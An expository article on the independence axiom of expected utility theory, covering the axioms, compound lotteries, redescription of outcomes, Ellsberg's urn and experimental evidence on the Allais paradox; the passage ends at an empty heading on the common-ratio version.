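# Which Real-World Choices Violate the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory

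## What the independence axiom says about lotteries

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. According to the theory, an agent should value an uncertain option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few general conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Independence is the most disputed of these axioms. Roughly, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third option.

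The independence axiom applies to lotteries, which are mathematical objects. People choose between actual options, such as jobs or ways of sharing out a treat, so someone has to decide which lottery represents each option before the axiom applies to the choice.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An *outcome* is what an agent ends up with, as the model describes it, once nothing remains uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors include in the outcome every fact about the agent's situation that matters to her. Strictly, then, "$100" is shorthand for a total fortune, though authors usually leave out whatever the decision will not change.

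A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, for instance a 60% chance of $50, a 30% chance of $80 and a 10% chance of nothing. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with a single outcome that has probability 1. A *mixture* is a lottery that gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Y with probability 1 − p. It is usually written pX + (1 − p)Y. The agent gets only one of X and Y, though the plus sign misleads many readers into thinking the agent gets both.

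X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. She *prefers* X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and she is *indifferent* (X ∼ Y) when both hold. Some economists equate preference with what an agent would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice.

### The axioms and the theorem

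The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, in their modern form, cover all lotteries X, Y and Z over a given set of outcomes:

- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then for some probability p, Y ∼ pX + (1 − p)Z.
- Independence: for every p greater than 0 and at most 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Continuity means that no outcome is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it spoils every gamble. (People who balk at this when the outcome is death will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.)

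The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where a lottery giving outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok is 4, and the preferences represented are the same. Utility is unique only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. So it makes no sense to use these numbers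 to call one outcome twice as good as another, or to compare one person's utilities with someone else's.

The same traveller shows why expected utility implies independence. Let M be a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. Its expected utility is 0.6, so she prefers Bangkok, which has a utility of 0.75. Now suppose both options are changed in the same way. She has a 60% chance of going to a fixed destination, whichever option she chose, and a 40% chance of getting her chosen option, Bangkok or M.

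| Shared destination (probability 0.6) | Mixture with Bangkok | Mixture with M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Cardiff | 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84 | 0.06 |

Making the shared destination better raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the gap alone. In general

EU(pX + (1 − p)Z) − EU(pY + (1 − p)Z) = p × [EU(X) − EU(Y)],

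because the term for Z appears in both totals and cancels. Since p is positive, the sign of the difference cannot change. It follows that if an agent's preferences do reverse when Z changes, no assignment of utilities to those outcomes will reproduce them, however ingenious. The words "those outcomes" matter, since a finer list of outcomes may leave no shared Z to cancel.

### Lotteries inside lotteries

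The mixture of M with Cardiff has two stages, a first draw that may lead to M, then M's own draw. The traveller reaches Cardiff with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.84 and Amsterdam with probability 0.16. The table also assumes that this two-stage lottery is the same as a single draw with those odds. This assumption is called the *reduction of compound lotteries*. *Risk*, a textbook chapter, lists it as a fifth axiom.

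Many presentations never list the assumption that a compound lottery is equivalent to the simple lottery with the same odds. Mongin (2019) explains in *The Allais paradox* that this assumption is easy to miss because writing lotteries as strings of probabilities makes the two lotteries one mathematical object, whether or not a real agent would treat them as the same. Someone who enjoys suspense may well prefer two draws to one at identical odds.

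This makes the axiom hard to test on its own. If people's choices conflict with expected utility, they may have violated independence, reduction, or both, and it is often impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Most theorists have blamed independence. Mongin suspects this is mainly because rival theories are easier to develop mathematically if they keep some form of reduction.

### Branches that exclude one another

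Independence would be an absurd rule for goods that a person consumes together. Whether you would rather add a left shoe or a glove to your basket depends on whether a right shoe is already in it. Economists call such goods complements, because each is worth more with the other.

Outcomes on different branches of a lottery cannot complement each other, because you only get one of them. Suppose you get a left shoe if a coin lands heads and a right shoe if it lands tails. You will never have the pair, so the possibility of getting the right shoe doesn't make the left shoe any more useful. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, find this idea in a remark by von Neumann and Morgenstern that two alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive, so that "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists".

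Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom. They mixed whole classes of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, whereas a modern author would mix the lotteries themselves. Mixing classes makes sense only if replacing a lottery with another from its class leaves the value of the mixture unchanged, which is already a form of independence. They compared this step to adding masses. But as Fishburn and Wakker point out, experiments have established that one object can replace another of equal mass without changing the total, while experiments on lotteries do not support the axiom in this way. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash stated the condition explicitly in print in 1950, and in 1952 the economist Edmond Malinvaud explained how the original theory already contained it.

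The economist Paul Samuelson was slow to accept the axiom, but by 1952 he was defending it. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) describes him as a severe critic at first, who wrote three papers against the theory in a few weeks of April and May 1950. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's article, he considered the theory a convenient approximation and refuted several bad arguments that its supporters sent him.

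Accounts of what changed Samuelson's mind differ in emphasis. The summary credits one sentence in a letter from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote that if action II never has a worse consequence than action I, and in some possible event has a better one, then any sane person prefers II. Fishburn and Wakker write that Savage first won Samuelson over by arguing that a clever bookmaker could exploit anyone who violates the axiom, and that Samuelson then found an argument he thought stronger. Samuelson's own words support this second account. Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, recalled that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive' convinced me". Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, restates the reasoning with a coin: if one side comes up, the other cannot, so a third lottery cannot contaminate the choice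 between the first two.

Savage's sentence is weaker than it looks. It implies independence if the "consequence" of an action in some event can itself be a lottery. If consequences are only final outcomes, it is only a dominance principle, which the French economist Maurice Allais could accept as part of rationality while rejecting independence.

Selden constructs an agent for whom the separate branches of a lottery complement each other, and its preferences look strange. The agent faces lotteries over bundles of two goods, say wine and milk. It scores each lottery by multiplying the average utility of the wine by the average utility of the milk, taking both averages across all the branches. Let the utility of a quantity be its square root. Four litres of wine with no milk then scores 2 × 0 = 0, and four litres of milk with no wine also scores 0. A fair coin toss between the two bundles scores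 1 × 1 = 1. The agent is indifferent between the bundles but prefers the toss to either, although the toss never delivers wine and milk together. Independence rules out these preferences, but it allows an agent to value wine and milk more when they arrive together, because a bundle of both is a single outcome and can have any utility.

The HET Website's *The Early Debates* records an early charge that the axiom wrongly rules out complementarity. Allais, best known for a pair of money choices in which many people violate the axiom, held that the chances within a lottery bear on one another and that an agent should not evaluate them in isolation. Samuelson's argument shows that a prize on one branch cannot be used on another, but this does not quite answer Allais. An agent who ends up on one branch may still care about what the other branches held, for example that she nearly won or that someone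 else had a fair chance. The dispute is then about whether such facts belong in the description of the outcome.

### Aversion to risk, and holding two things at once

An agent can satisfy independence and still strongly dislike risk in money. *Risk* describes an agent who would rather have £100 for sure than a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. If the utilities of £0, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 1 for the sure £100. The axioms don't require utility to be proportional to money, and economists usually model risk aversion by having each extra pound add less utility than the one before. The axiom does rule out valuing a gamble at less than its expected utility because the utilities of its outcomes vary.

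The independence axiom is about mixing lotteries by probability, not adding their payoffs, so a preference can change when the same gamble is added to both options without violating the axiom. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by its average payoff minus half its standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Gambles B and C each pay £0 or £20 on the toss of a separate fair coin, so each has an average of 10, a standard deviation of 10 and a score of 5. Option A is £5 for sure, which also scores 5. Now add B to both A and C. A and B together pay £5 or £25, and score 15 − 5 = 10. C and B together pay £0, £20 or £40, and score about 20 − 7.1 = 12.9, because two separate coins partly offset each other. The agent is indifferent between A and C, but prefers C with B to A with B.

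This pattern does not violate independence, because the agent who has "A with B" collects both payoffs. An expected utility maximiser, who satisfies independence by construction, can show the same pattern. If utility is the square root of the money, A and C each have an expected utility of about 2.24, while A and B together have 3.62 and C and B together have 3.82. Two payoffs that arrive together form one outcome, in which a win on one can offset a loss on the other, and the axiom does not restrict that.

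The first agent's scoring rule violates the axiom, but only mixtures can show it. A and C score the same, so independence requires a half chance of A and a half chance of B to tie with a half chance of C and a half chance of B. The first mixture pays £5 with probability 1/2, and £0 or £20 with probability 1/4 each. Its average and standard deviation are both 7.5, so it scores 3.75. The second mixture pays £0 or £20 with equal probability, and scores 5.

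### The sure-thing principle

Savage's *sure-thing principle* is closely related to independence, and writers have often confused the two. It concerns *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world and need not come with probabilities. If two acts give the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the coming election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. The principle alone is weaker than expected utility because it allows an outcome's value to depend on the state in which it occurs. An agent can satisfy it and still prefer £10 if it rains to £10 if a coin lands heads, even when she thinks the two events equally likely. Both acts yield the same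 lottery, so her preference between them is not a preference between lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker show that, given the usual ordering and continuity conditions, independence and the sure-thing principle are equivalent when the states have known probabilities that can be divided as finely as one likes and the agent cares only about the lottery an act generates.

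## How a physical choice becomes a choice between lotteries

When a shopper chooses between a bottled drink and a tinned one, a modeller can usually write her options as lotteries or acts in more than one way. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, divides a decision problem into options, outcomes and *states of the world*, the facts that determine which outcome each option leads to. To test independence, the modeller has to specify all three, and also decide whose choice it is, which probabilities to use, when the uncertainty ends, and what must stay the same from one choice to the next.

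### Cocoa or lemonade

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is wondering whether to buy cocoa or lemonade for the weekend without knowing what the weather will be. Suppose that hot and cold weather are equally likely and that her utilities are as follows. (The tea comes in later.)

| Drink | Hot weekend | Cold weekend | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | 10 | 2 | 6 |
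| Cocoa | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Tea | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Lemonade has a higher expected utility than cocoa, so she buys lemonade.

Suppose the modeller counts only the drink as the outcome. Buying lemonade then leads to "lemonade" whatever the weather. But how much the buyer likes this outcome still depends on the weather, which conflicts with another of Savage's axioms, *State Neutrality*, under which learning the actual state should not change how an agent ranks the outcomes. The modeller can fix this by including the weather in the outcomes, which become "lemonade in hot weather", "lemonade in cold weather" and so on. The modeller must divide them further if the buyer might share the drink with a friend who loves lemonade or with one who loves cocoa. Finer outcomes make Savage's axioms more plausible, but his theory then also requires preferences over impossible acts, such as one that yields "lemonade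 in hot weather" when it is cold.

To explain what she buys, the model has to use her own estimate of the chance of heat, so the 50% must be hers. With these utilities she should buy lemonade whenever she thinks the chance of heat is above 7/16, or about 44%, so a modeller who trusts the forecast more than she does may predict the wrong drink. Economists speak of choice under *risk* when the agent knows the probabilities and of choice under *uncertainty* when she has to rely on her own judgement. Stefánsson uses a looser test, treating a choice as one under risk if the agent finds it suitable to act as if she knew the probabilities. For example, a patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients can reasonably use that figure, even if nobody can know her true chance. A new technology such as solar geoengineering may have important outcomes that nobody has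 thought of, and then nobody can write down a complete lottery.

Probabilities can also depend on the option. If the friend who loves lemonade is more likely to visit when there is lemonade in the house, the visit needs a different probability in each lottery. A list of outcomes and probabilities can show this easily, but a table of acts and states can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a smoker is deciding whether to quit. If the states are the possible lengths of her life, smoking may look better in every column because she enjoys it, but the table omits that smoking makes the shorter lives more likely. The sure-thing principle is plausible only when the acts do not affect the probabilities of the states, so the modeller would have to choose different states, such as how her body tends to react to smoke.

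The shopper's options depend on what she believes. If she thinks the shop will exchange an unopened bottle on Saturday morning, she can buy lemonade and swap it for cocoa if the day turns out cold, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 to her. An observer who hasn't heard about exchanges sees her buy the same bottle and writes down the wrong lottery. When she learns the weather matters for the same reason. If she learned it before going to the shop, her prospects would again be worth 9.5, with the same odds and the same drinks on the shelf. Waiting can also change the prize. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, point out that an agent may be able to consume a sure prize at once but can consume a gamble's prize only after the draw.

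Whether a preference appears to have reversed can depend on who counts as the agent. If two flatmates take turns to shop, and on identical forecasts one buys lemonade and the other cocoa, neither has reversed a preference. But if we treat the household as the agent, rather than the person at the till, it appears to have done so.

It is harder to say what must stay fixed between two choices, because the agent can learn from the options themselves. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which an agent would rather go to an acquaintance's home for tea than not go, but prefers not to go when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about the acquaintance from the offer, so tea in that house is no longer what she took it to be, and her choices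 only look inconsistent. A test of independence runs the same risk, since the part that the two options share must change between the first choice and the second, and the agent may draw conclusions from the change. The modeller also has to make sure that the agent does not keep the prize from the first choice while making the second, or she will be choosing between bundles of prizes.

### Why a test needs two choices

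No single preference between two different lotteries can violate expected utility theory. If each outcome's utility is set to its probability in the preferred lottery minus its probability in the other, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. The difference is the sum of the squares of those utilities, which is always positive. For example, someone who prefers a 30% chance of £10 to a 50% chance of £10 gets a utility of −0.2 for £10 and 0.2 for nothing, so the lottery she chose is ahead by 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. These utilities imply that she prefers nothing to £10, which the axioms allow. A modeller who assumes that people like money has added a second preference, for £10 over nothing.

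The two choices also have to be related in the way the axiom describes, with only the shared component changing. The shopper has already chosen lemonade over cocoa. Suppose the shop now runs a promotion in which she orders either drink, and gets it if the weekend is cold but gets tea if it is hot. If the outcome is just the drink, she is choosing between a lottery with equal chances of lemonade and tea and one with equal chances of cocoa and tea. Independence requires her to order lemonade again, but she orders cocoa, because it gives her 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 and lemonade gives her 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5.

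Since she maximises expected utility by construction, the error must be in how her choices were described. The weather determines both whether she gets her order and how much she will enjoy it. Once the outcomes include the weather, the promotion can never yield "lemonade in hot weather", so it is not a mixture of her original purchase with tea. An observer who could not see her utilities could test this explanation by using a coin toss instead of the weather to decide whether she gets her order. If heads means tea and tails means her order, lemonade is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 and cocoa is worth 5. She should therefore go back to lemonade, and if she still ordered cocoa, the weather would not explain her choice.

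The independence axiom predicts what someone will order in a shop only if we also assume that we have identified her options correctly, that we have described the outcomes and probabilities as she sees them, that she treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single draw, and that her tastes have not changed in the meantime. If the prediction fails, the axiom or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this qualification when it calls a well-known pair of money choices a definite violation "given how the options have been described".

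Even the layout of the model can change which principle is being tested. Lotteries contain no states, so a modeller who draws a table with a column for each numbered ball in an urn has moved from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to Savage's, and is now testing the sure-thing principle instead of independence. Baccelli and Mongin consider this switch technically inappropriate, but they follow it because it is so entrenched among philosophers.

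### Ellsberg's urn

The difference between the two principles matters most when nobody gives the agent probabilities. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described such choices in 1961, and Baccelli and Mongin use a small version. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. The agent chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

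| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg himself would bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second, and he thought this reasonable. In both choices he preferred the bet whose chance of winning he knew. Red has a chance of exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. "Black or yellow" has a chance of exactly 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

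These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, and we can show this without assigning any probabilities. The two bets in each pair give the same prize if the ball is yellow. The second pair differs from the first only in raising that shared prize from nothing to $100, yet the preference reverses. Nor can the agent simply be betting on whichever event she thinks more likely. If she were, she would think red more likely than black, and "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow". But yellow appears on both sides of the second comparison, so it implies that black is more likely than red, which contradicts the first.

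Whether she violates independence depends on which probabilities the modeller adds. If the modeller gives black a probability of 0.2, red offers a 1/3 chance of $100 against 0.2 for black, and "red or yellow" offers 0.8 against 2/3 for "black or yellow". She takes the better chance of $100 in the first choice and the worse one in the second. After removing what the lotteries share, both choices are between $100 and nothing, so she has violated the axiom. The same is true for any other probability of black except 1/3. At 1/3, which is the natural guess, the bets on red and on black are the same lottery, so independence does not apply to her strict preference between them. That preference instead violates the assumption that only outcomes and their probabilities matter to her.

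A finer description can make sense of Ellsberg's choices. Baccelli and Mongin use a device from earlier work in which the balls carry numbers. Ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 can each be black or yellow, so the urn has four possible compositions. The composition now serves as the state, and the chance of winning that it gives the agent serves as the outcome. If each ball is equally likely to come up, the chances are these:

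| Bet | Two black | One black, one yellow (two ways) | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the agent thinks the four compositions equally likely and her utility for a chance of winning is its square root. Red then has an expected utility of about 0.58 and black 0.49, while "red or yellow" has 0.80 and "black or yellow" 0.82. She therefore has Ellsberg's preferences while maximising expected utility over chances. The sure-thing principle no longer links the two choices, because the pairs now differ in more than a shared outcome. With two yellow balls in the urn, for example, the first choice is between chances of 1/3 and 0 and the second between chances of 1 and 2/3. Of the three paradoxes that Baccelli and Mongin examine, redescription works best for this one, which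 they attribute to its changing the states as well as the outcomes. The principle that survives is about chances of winning, whereas the one Ellsberg attacked was about money.

### A description that fits any ranking

An agent could well care about the weather or the contents of an urn. But the mathematics doesn't restrict a modeller to facts an agent could care about when describing outcomes, and without some restriction, every ranking of lotteries fits the theory.

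To prove this, take any ranking of any collection of lotteries, however odd, that can be written as a function V, with a higher number for a lottery that the agent likes more. Let L be a lottery that gives prizes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Relabel each prize xᵢ as the outcome "xᵢ, won in L", and give all of these outcomes the same utility, V(L). The expected utility of L is then

p₁V(L) + p₂V(L) + … + pₙV(L) = V(L),

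because the probabilities add up to 1. The same steps work for every lottery on the list, so expected utility reproduces the whole ranking.

Suppose an agent prefers £10 to £20, and prefers a fair coin toss between the two to either. A function V represents these preferences, with a value of 3 for a sure £10, 1 for a sure £20 and 7 for the toss. If the outcomes are just sums of money, the expected utility of the toss must be halfway between the utilities of £10 and £20, so no utility function fits the agent's preferences. If the outcomes are relabelled to include how the money was won, "£10, won in the toss" and "£20, won in the toss" can each have a utility of 7. The toss then has an expected utility of 7, and the agent's preferences fit expected utility theory.

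After relabelling, independence holds only because there is nothing left for it to rule out. The axiom applies to lotteries that have a component in common, and no two relabelled lotteries on the list share even one outcome. A mixture of L with some other lottery Z would have to contain both prizes "won in L" and prizes "won in Z", and nothing on the list contains both. (The modeller can add such mixtures and rank them by expected utility too, but nobody could offer them as options.) Baccelli and Mongin call this *logical triviality* and distinguish it from the more familiar complaint that redescription is too easy because a modeller can cite so many possible considerations. Even a plausible redescription can be logically trivial. They would prefer a description under which the axiom, given the agent's first preference, implies the second one that seemed to break it.

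Decision theorists warned early against redefining consequences too freely. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that adding regret to a prize of nothing gives the theory flexibility, but "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky wrote that if nothing constrains the interpretation of consequences, one can always choose it so that the axioms hold, and "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". It becomes normatively empty because a rule that nobody can break gives no advice. MacCrimmon and Larsson made a similar point in 1979 about another of Savage's axioms, P4, according to which the size of a prize should not affect which event an agent would rather stake it on. They argued that the axiom would be a tautology if theorists redefined the consequences at every apparent violation. They wanted a balance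 "between redefining consequences to avoid a violation and letting a violation stand", but in that passage they did not say where it lies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to the charge that expected utility theory is empty. Some theorists limit which differences between outcomes count, either by asking what an agent could reasonably care about or by looking for the simplest account that fits her preferences as a whole. Others accept that no one can violate the theory, and use it to organise what an agent believes and wants.

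The shopper shows why the charge does not apply to every redescription. "Lemonade in hot weather" can be an outcome of an ordinary purchase, of the shop's promotion and of the version with a coin, so a utility inferred from one of these choices helps to predict the others, and the prediction can fail. "£10, won in the toss" is an outcome of exactly one lottery, so its utility predicts only the choices it was inferred from. A modeller who adds an outcome to the list therefore risks more failed predictions the more lotteries it belongs to.

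### The utility of gambling

Long before anyone stated the independence axiom, economists were including the pleasure or discomfort of gambling itself in the outcomes of lotteries. Diecidue and colleagues report that up to 1944 economists treated this as the main cause of departures from expected utility. In 1890, Alfred Marshall disapproved of the pleasures of gambling because, he said, they tend to produce "a restless, feverish character".

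Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their theory left out a "specific utility of gambling". They wrote that this concept "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level", and added in a footnote that anyone who had seriously tried to axiomatise it would probably agree. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) argues that people have often misread von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities because they paid too little attention to this omission. Stefánsson connects the omission with the reduction of compound lotteries, which rules out preferring a longer game to a shorter one at the same odds.

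In its loosest form a utility of gambling is as empty as the relabelling of prizes. Diecidue and colleagues write it as a cost C that may depend on both options, so that the agent finds a sure outcome x at least as good as a gamble P when

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P),

where W is the value each option would have if gambling as such did not matter. Now choose C so that W(x) − W(P) + C(x, P) equals 1 whenever the agent prefers x, 0 when she is indifferent and −1 when she prefers P. The formula then fits any preferences whatever, even intransitive ones, which the relabelling by V could not handle. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that Tversky may have had this in mind in 1967, when he wrote that the approach yields no testable predictions. Mosteller and Nogee, who ran the first experimental test of expected utility in 1951, preferred to postpone the subject until someone found a way of testing arguments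 about it.

The model that Diecidue and colleagues propose is much more restrictive. One function gives the value of sure outcomes, another gives the utility of prizes in gambles, and the agent fully satisfies independence among gambles. Suppose a sure sum is worth its amount in pounds and a gamble is worth its average payoff minus 5. A sure £100 is then worth 100, but if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting £99 instead, the value drops to just under 95. An agent who is risk-averse only because each extra pound adds less utility would value the two options almost equally, so an experimenter could tell the two kinds of agent apart.

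The agent in this model violates *stochastic dominance*, the rule that improving an option's prizes without changing their probabilities cannot make the option worse. She prefers a sure £100 to a coin toss between £100 and £102, which is worth only 101 − 5 = 96 to her, although the toss can never pay less. Diecidue and colleagues prove that a utility of gambling in this model always leads to such violations, and they speculate that this was the contradiction von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind. Bleichrodt and Schmidt later kept dominance and gave up transitivity instead.

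Yet the agent may have an ordinary reason for her choice. Diecidue and colleagues mention a case in which she can collect a sure prize immediately but must sign a contract before taking any gamble. If the contract costs £5, the toss pays £95 or £97 after that cost, so it makes sense to prefer the sure £100. An experimenter can test whether the fee explains her choice by waiving it.

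## Allais's two choices about money

In May 1952, at a Paris conference on the theory of risk, Maurice Allais gave some choice problems to Leonard Savage, who was there to defend expected utility theory. Savage's answers contradicted the theory. According to Mongin, historians generally believe the problems included the pair of choices Allais published in 1953, which economists now call the Allais paradox. The chooser picks between A and B and then between C and D. The table gives each option's prizes, in francs, and their probabilities.

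| Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Allais expected a very prudent person to prefer A to B and D to C. No utility function over sums of money allows both preferences. If she prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

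0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0),

and adding 0.89u(0) to both sides gives

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is the expected utility of D, so she should prefer C. The derivation works for any u, so it doesn't matter how little she would gain from the extra 400 million.

Allais's two choices test the independence axiom. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A and B both give 100 million in the same 89% of cases and differ only in the other 11%, where A gives 100 million and B gives L. C and D differ in the same way, but their shared 89% gives nothing. Under independence, changing the shared part cannot reverse the preference between 100 million and L. This conclusion also depends on the reduction of compound lotteries, because B and D are treated as equivalent to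 two-stage lotteries.

### Allais's reasons

Allais's main reason was certainty. A guarantees a fortune, and a prudent person may refuse to risk it for a larger one. Neither C nor D guarantees anything, so she may choose between them by a bolder criterion, such as the average gain, which is 50 million for D and 11 million for C.

Allais also relied on his view that the chances within a lottery affect one another. Choosing B over A adds one chance in a hundred of getting nothing, and so does choosing D over C. That is the only chance of getting nothing in B, but D has 89 others, and Allais thought that the added chance mattered less there. Mongin finds this reason less natural to consider while choosing, because it compares lotteries from different choices. But it is more general, since it can apply when no option is certain. MacCrimmon and Larsson found in 1979 that violations still occur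 when a suitable uncertain lottery replaces the sure prize, so certainty cannot be the whole explanation.

Allais meant the example as an argument about the "rational man", not as a prediction about real people. Even expected utility theory's defenders in Paris mostly conceded that the theory described real people badly, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose. Allais required only that a rational person have ordered preferences, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect stochastic dominance. Choosing A and D meets all three conditions. Mongin concludes that Allais's two reasons can defend these choices against a charge of irrationality, but do not show that a rational person must make them.

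### How often people choose A and D

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 but did not publish the results until 1979, when he reported that 46% of the answers to this problem violated the theory. Mongin lists five studies from 1968 to 1979 in which the rate ran from 27% to 61%. The highest figure comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who used prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. They found that 82% preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, and 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. (These percentages imply that at least 65% made both choices, but Kahneman and Tversky reported 61%.)

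Later experiments produced much more varied results. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. Their data include three experiments by John Conlisk (1989) and a large Dutch study by Huck and Müller (2012). They also include experiments by Starmer (1992) and Baillon and colleagues (2016) in which the reverse pattern, B and C, was the more common violation. The percentages below are rounded.

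| Experiment | Participants | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, large imaginary prizes | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, same prizes, options shown in stages | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 49 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller, large imaginary prizes | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, small imaginary prizes | 501 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
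| Huck and Müller, small real prizes | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Starmer, small real prizes | 124 | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

In Huck and Müller's study, the size of the prizes seems to matter more than whether they are real. Small imaginary prizes and small real ones gave similar results, while large imaginary prizes roughly doubled the share choosing A and D. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that, across all the experiments, paying real prizes lowers the frequency of the pattern by about 10 percentage points, but the effect is not statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments from the same article. The pattern is also more frequent when the middle prize is close to the top one, as it was in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

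In Conlisk's staged version, participants could see the shared part of the options as a separate stage, and most of them chose as independence requires. When they saw a single list of odds for each option, half did not. If people treated a compound lottery and its single-draw equivalent alike, the presentation should not have mattered, so part of the paradox may be a failure of reduction rather than independence. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest instead that the staged version is easier to think about and so produces fewer errors.

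The reverse pattern violates independence too. It tends to appear when experimenters change how the risky option divides its probability between prizes. In Allais's version, moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points from 100 million and gives 10 to the top prize and 1 to nothing. Starmer split the transferred probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, and Baillon and colleagues split it almost evenly. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that with Allais's numbers, people tend to treat 10% and 11% as the same and take the larger prize. An even split makes the difference too large to ignore. The reverse pattern is hard for Allais to explain, because an even split keeps the guarantee and gives a prudent chooser more reason to take it.

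### The common-ratio version

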